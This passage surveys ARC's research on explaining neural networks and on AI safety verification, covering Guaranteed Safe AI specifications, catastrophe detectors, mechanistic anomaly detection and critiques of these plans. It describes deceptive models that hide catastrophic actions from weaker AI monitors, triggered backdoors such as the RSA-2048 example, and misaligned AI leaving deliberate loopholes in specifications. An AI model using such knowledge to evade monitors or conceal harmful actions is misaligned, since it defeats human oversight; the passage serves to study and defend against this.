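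The Phase 1 outcome is consistent with the matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good mechanistic estimator exists. But it shows that ARC's advantage on shallow, wide networks had not carried over to narrow ones with 32 layers, even with $50,000 in prizes. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence than one in Phase 1 would have been, since the organisers changed the networks to suit such methods. ARC also offered separate prizes for algorithms that improve understanding, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

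### A counterexample to a stronger conjecture

On December 4, 2026, ARC reported a setback for the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had made this conjecture in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. Sampling's squared error after *m* samples is proportional to 1/*m*, and the sum of these errors over every *m* is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its error to shrink a little faster than 1/*m*.

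The researchers found such estimators for several problems, including random logic puzzles. Then, in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, which ARC verified in Lean. The counterexample does not apply to the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in that principle.

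The loss matters because a finite total is a purely formal property, so if it were always achievable, AI systems could have searched for estimators that had it, and some of those might have been mechanistic. The test would still have been imperfect, because some refined sampling methods also beat plain random sampling in this way. "Mechanistic" still has only an informal definition, which makes the search harder to automate.

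The project took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a strategic mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI would probably be able to solve soon. ARC has since shifted effort towards conceptual work and preparing for more capable AI systems.

### Finding explanations for trained networks

Random weights need no explanation, so the successes on random networks didn't test whether anyone can find the explanation π. Training makes the problem much harder. ARC's methods start from bell curves and track the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular complicated departures important. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction. The base case is the random weights that every network starts with. The inductive step, which is still missing, is a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights.

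ARC's first serious attempt used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. Cumulant propagation can fail here because the largest cumulants are not always the low-order ones. ARC instead uses an explanation that contains a list of coefficients describing the function the network computes. The average output can then be written as an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients. By November 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it still needed a faster method for layers that were merely large.

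ARC has also studied tiny networks trained on exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Its AlgZoo collection of small models includes one with 432 parameters. In June 2026 the ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and giving it to an estimator. He called continued failure on such examples "a huge red flag".

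The matching sampling principle guarantees only that a good explanation exists. A separate version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training data, and produces the explanation π in about the same time as training takes. If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

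Winer uses cryptography to explain why it could help to watch training, even though the finished weights determine everything the network does. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble programs so that no fast procedure can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. An observer who recorded each piece of structure as training created it would not have to unscramble the weights.

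But watching training has a practical drawback. A company that keeps building on an old base model would have no record of how that model's structure arose, and might have to train a new model from scratch.

Nobody knows what form the explanation should take, but ARC's best guess is a kind of compression. The difficulty is that a short program can be slow to run. For example, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed would exactly reproduce the weights of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, but running it would mean repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that an explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

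### Patterns learned from the real world

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He set out his objections in a series of posts that ARC shared on its blog. His biggest worry concerns patterns that a network picks up from its data. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people wrote it that way, and analysing the weights will not explain how Obama became president. An explanation of the network therefore has to take some facts of this kind as given. But if it can also take as given that "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", it explains nothing and would not expose a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

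He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. Adding gravity would improve an explanation of the network by most ordinary standards. A search that rewards such improvements might try to rediscover Newton's theory and use up its budget before it reached anything related to deception.

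In the discussion that followed, one ARC researcher conceded that no realistic safety application can avoid the first problem, because any model that raises safety concerns learns from real data. A researcher who had returned to ARC gave a fuller answer in 2026. ARC now separates facts about the data, which it may learn from examples, from facts about the computation, all of which it aims to explain mechanistically. For instance, an estimator should be able to derive how much a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when the program loses its queen.

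The explanation should include simple facts about the data in preference to complicated ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

In response to the gravity example, ARC says it no longer needs to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps the estimator answer typical questions about it. The estimator would handle unimportant details by running for longer. The researcher acknowledged that it is still an open question which facts about the outside world to include.

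Winer argues for treating data and weights differently because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way. It is therefore safer to measure how often users ask for homework help than to judge a model from its past behaviour. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. An estimator can use samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. Its error is smaller than that from running the network on the same samples, though both errors shrink at the same rate as more samples are added. ARC had spent very little time on harder cases.

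These replies make ARC's goal clearer and more ambitious. ARC can no longer dismiss a regularity in a network's computation as a brute fact, yet it has no complete explanation of even a modest trained network. Matolcsi's concern about real-world data may be solvable, but ARC can't test its answer properly until it can explain networks trained on exact, artificial tasks.

### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its research as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but gradient descent discovers far more complicated ones. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds.

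He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, handling models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi put the chance at about zero and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

Christiano considers the bet worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the bet fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of the post, or by about February to August 2027.

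## What takes the place of a trusted specification

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. If a household robot's specification forbids it to strike people but doesn't mention locking them in, a robot proven to meet that specification could still lock them in. A misaligned AI writing the specification could leave such a gap on purpose and then prove, correctly, that a dangerous model meets it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore separates validation, which checks whether the specified properties are desirable, from verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scalable methods for finding loopholes in specifications among its research areas.

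### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for verification. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

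The world model lets a proof cover consequences as well as outputs. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, depends on facts about the world that do not appear in the text of the advice. The world model doesn't have to be perfect, because the guarantee can allow for its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification in reality with probability at least

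(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few narrow properties |
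| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, each audited by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want |

At Level 5, AI could write most of the specification without anyone having to trust it, provided that people can understand each part and see how the parts combine. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once and deciding which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. A system must also be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is no pressure to keep optimising, as there is with an open-ended reward.

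In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann describes a similar division of labour. AI searches for a proof or certificate, and a small trusted program checks it. People must still trust the specification and the assumptions around it, so the programme funds tools that would help them audit both by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other work looks at how to combine the preferences of the people a specification affects.

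In 2024 the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". By 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) had already widened the planned toolkit to cover software and hardware verification. This work is more likely to succeed because engineers can often write specifications for software and hardware, but it does not provide a definition of harm for a general-purpose AI.

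### Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that the framework just moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification as one method among several, but would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why.

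The talk's main example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Faster AI theorem-provers wouldn't solve this problem, because the missing knowledge is about biology.

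Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but denied that it could replace work on AI safety. Machine learning will still outperform explicit software at some tasks. Limiting AI to tools that give advice is not safe either, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks for the best action and carries it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the worry about world models in their paper. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an accurate model inside an AI may not be one that people can read, which weakens the second argument. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this tension between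 accuracy and readability for models of human behaviour. They suggest specifying a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them, though a wide range would make the proof harder.

### Catastrophe detectors

Hilton's 2024 post refers only to "desired properties", so ARC's substitute for a specification comes from its other texts.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, also from 2024, describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant *M* that reads a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). Developers build a catastrophe detector *C* instead of writing a definition of large-scale harm, and estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1, meaning that the detector flags the action. If *C* is also a neural network, the two form one larger network, so ARC's methods for estimating a network's average output apply to the combined network.

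*C* can miss most catastrophes as long as it has some chance of catching each one. Suppose a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe on one input in a million, and *C* detects one attempt in a thousand. *C* then outputs 1 about once in a billion inputs, which is too rare for ordinary testing to find. But a harmless model should trigger *C* far less often, because catastrophic plans are too complex to produce by accident. A good enough estimate of how often *C* outputs 1 would therefore tell the two models apart.

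In an appendix, ARC said it did not know how to build the detector it needs. The detector, *C*, must have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and it must raise so few false alarms that a model could be useful while almost never triggering it. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker AI that people trust examine the suggestions of the stronger AI, *M*. The weaker AI would have more time than *M* and could question *M* about each part of a plan, run its own experiments and flag anything it did not understand. In 2025 ARC suggested building such a system from GPT-5 models.

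The appendix describes two ways this could fail:

- *M* might find catastrophic actions that the weaker AI has no chance of recognising. If *M* knew which these were, it could act catastrophically while appearing harmless.
- Some harmless actions might fool the weaker AI into raising an alarm, much as small changes to an image can fool a classifier. If this happened more often than a deceptive model gave itself away, the estimate could not distinguish the two.

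Flagging whatever the weaker AI does not understand helps with the first failure but worsens the second, especially as *M*'s useful work becomes harder to follow. ARC still thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability than at finding a useful detector, so it did not prioritize building better detectors.

A detector built from language models resembles level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where a black-box AI interprets the rules. Using such a detector therefore still requires trust, but less of it. An unreliable detector can be useful if its errors are partly random, whereas a proof gives no protection against a harm that the specification leaves out.

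The estimate also depends on which inputs it covers. In one of Christiano's examples, a deceptive model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Testers who don't know the factors have an astronomically small chance of including them in a test, so even an accurate estimate of the probability of misbehavior on test inputs would be close to zero. ARC hopes to incorporate into its estimates any information the model has about future inputs. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, knew of no proposed way to do this.

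### Mechanistic anomaly detection

To handle a model that fools *C*, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to catch outputs that look normal but arise for an unusual reason. In an interview with Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

The plan ARC outlined in 2025 has four steps:

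1. Make *C* robust enough that *M* can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
2. Find an explanation of why *C*(*M*(*x*)) is normally 0 on the training data.
3. Build an anomaly detector *A* that outputs 1 when *C*(*M*(*x*)) is 0 for some other reason.
4. Train *M* to minimise the average of max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}, while searching for inputs that make this average as large as possible.

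The maximum is 1 if either detector outputs 1, so *M* scores well only if *C* finds nothing wrong and does so for the usual reason.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in late 2022, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally the diamond stays on camera because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies. This is true even if the replica is perfect to the atom, because the usual explanation is that the atoms stay put under small disturbances, but the robber caused a huge disturbance and carefully restored the original arrangement.

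A complex model may have many normal reasons for one behaviour, and developers may not know which are good. ARC proposes preparing the training data so that bad reasons account for less than a small share ε of the behaviour. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour then counts as plausibly good. The system flags a new input if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain the model's behaviour on it.

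For example, suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and ε is 1%. Every plausibly good set must include the 90% and 9.9% reasons, so the system accepts inputs that either of them explains. It flags an input that only the 0.1% reason explains, because a set can leave that reason out and still cover 99.9% of cases. If a billion equally common reasons produced the behaviour instead, and ε were one in a billion, a plausibly good set could leave out any one of them, so the system might raise false alarms on ordinary inputs.

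### False alarms and missed betrayals

ARC considers false alarms about new situations a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, the system may flag the AI's first clever defence against a robber as readily as it flags tampering with the cameras. In Matolcsi's example, a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots and the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots. It is unclear why this defence should count as the usual reason for the diamond's safety if tampering does not. Matolcsi suspected that even a new type of drill might set off an alarm.

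ARC's proposed solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that fact explains both the camera image and the plate's reading, whether or not anyone tried to steal it. A robber who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. A later version of the idea involves leaving out half of the AI's actions. If the AI was honestly defending the diamond, the remaining actions may fail to protect it, but the sensors will still agree. If the actions were part of a cover-up, the remaining half may fool only one sensor, so that one shows a diamond and the other shows none.

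Matolcsi thought this idea was clever but saw little connection between it and heuristic explanations. He also pointed out that a robber might tamper with the sensors too. An honest AI would then have to defend every camera, and leaving out half of its actions would produce the same disagreement that is supposed to reveal a dishonest AI. He said ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

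The method could also fail to detect an attack by a deceptive model. ARC hopes that the model's honest answers during training and its later attack would come from different mechanisms, but Matolcsi objected that the model would do both for the same reason, to gain power in the long run.

### Safe distillation

ARC also studies a simpler problem, safe distillation, which does require a formal specification. Developers train a faster model *U* to do the same tasks as a slow model *T* that they trust. *T* serves as the specification, so it is clear what counts as an anomaly. The aim is to detect when *U* departs from what *T* would have done, using only about as much computation as *U* needs.

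Matolcsi doubted that even this would be feasible. In his example, *U* is a strong chess network and *T* is a search through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal activity to parts of the search. Without such a match, he did not see how an explanation could detect *U* playing a bad move on purpose. He concluded that a reliable but slow detector or trusted model would not help much, because ARC would still have to identify anomalies from examples.

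### Where anomaly detection stands

Winer wrote in his 2026 overview of the Alignment Research Center's work that Matolcsi's critique predates much of what ARC now considers central, but he was at least as pessimistic about anomaly detection. He wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the problem aside while it tried to understand why models perform well. An undated post called *MAD Agenda* does propose concrete mathematical conjectures, so Winer's "nobody" may be too strong.

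Experiments with other methods have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the techniques might be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones. These results are weak evidence about ARC's proposal, because it depends on explanations that nobody can yet produce for language models.

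### Whether anyone can check an explanation

A small program can check every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether an honest person or a scheming AI wrote it. ARC's heuristic explanations do not yet have this advantage, because an author can cherry-pick true facts. ARC lists cherry-picking among its open problems and wants to ensure that the way researchers find an explanation does not systematically bias the estimate.

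ARC plans to find explanations by automatic search, so they would not come from an author with a motive to deceive. But a search can still favour convenient facts, and people may not understand the resulting explanation well enough to notice.

Some checking may be possible if explanations turn out to be compressed versions of networks. In ARC's 2025 sketch of this idea, the estimator would check that the compressed version reproduces the original weights. However, the estimate is reliable only if the compressed version cannot be efficiently compressed further, and the sketch includes no test for this. The estimator could therefore confirm that an explanation is correct, but not that it is complete.

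### What people want

Even a complete explanation of a network would not show which of its behaviours are good. Winer's outline of ARC's plan includes a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, though it may be too slow to use in practice. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to. He prefers an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. It would have to be rewarded for making the world better rather than for persuading users that it had.

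A commenter on Christiano's 2026 post argued that no fact inside a model can settle the question. The commenter's example was an employee following a manager's intent. Whether the employee has done so depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how others are affected and whether the employee could have asked, so the same action can be right in one setting and wrong in another. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed data it should not have. Another commenter suggested that ARC might be able to predict how a model will behave in new situations but would still need to define what matters about that behaviour.

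In the same discussion, Christiano explained how ARC might manage without such a definition. An estimator would never report that a model "is trying to take over", but developers could use it to estimate how likely an incident would be to look horribly wrong if they investigated it. That probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This replaces a definition of harm with a prediction of what human investigators would conclude.

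The prediction is useless if the model can take over without the investigators noticing. Christiano suggested asking instead what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thought an answer would be a huge advance, but "still far from bulletproof". ARC now works on computations with a precise meaning and plans to move on to things people can observe. The hardest stage would be referring to the hidden cause of the observations, such as the diamond itself rather than its image on camera. Christiano said he had some ideas about why this should work, but not a complete account.
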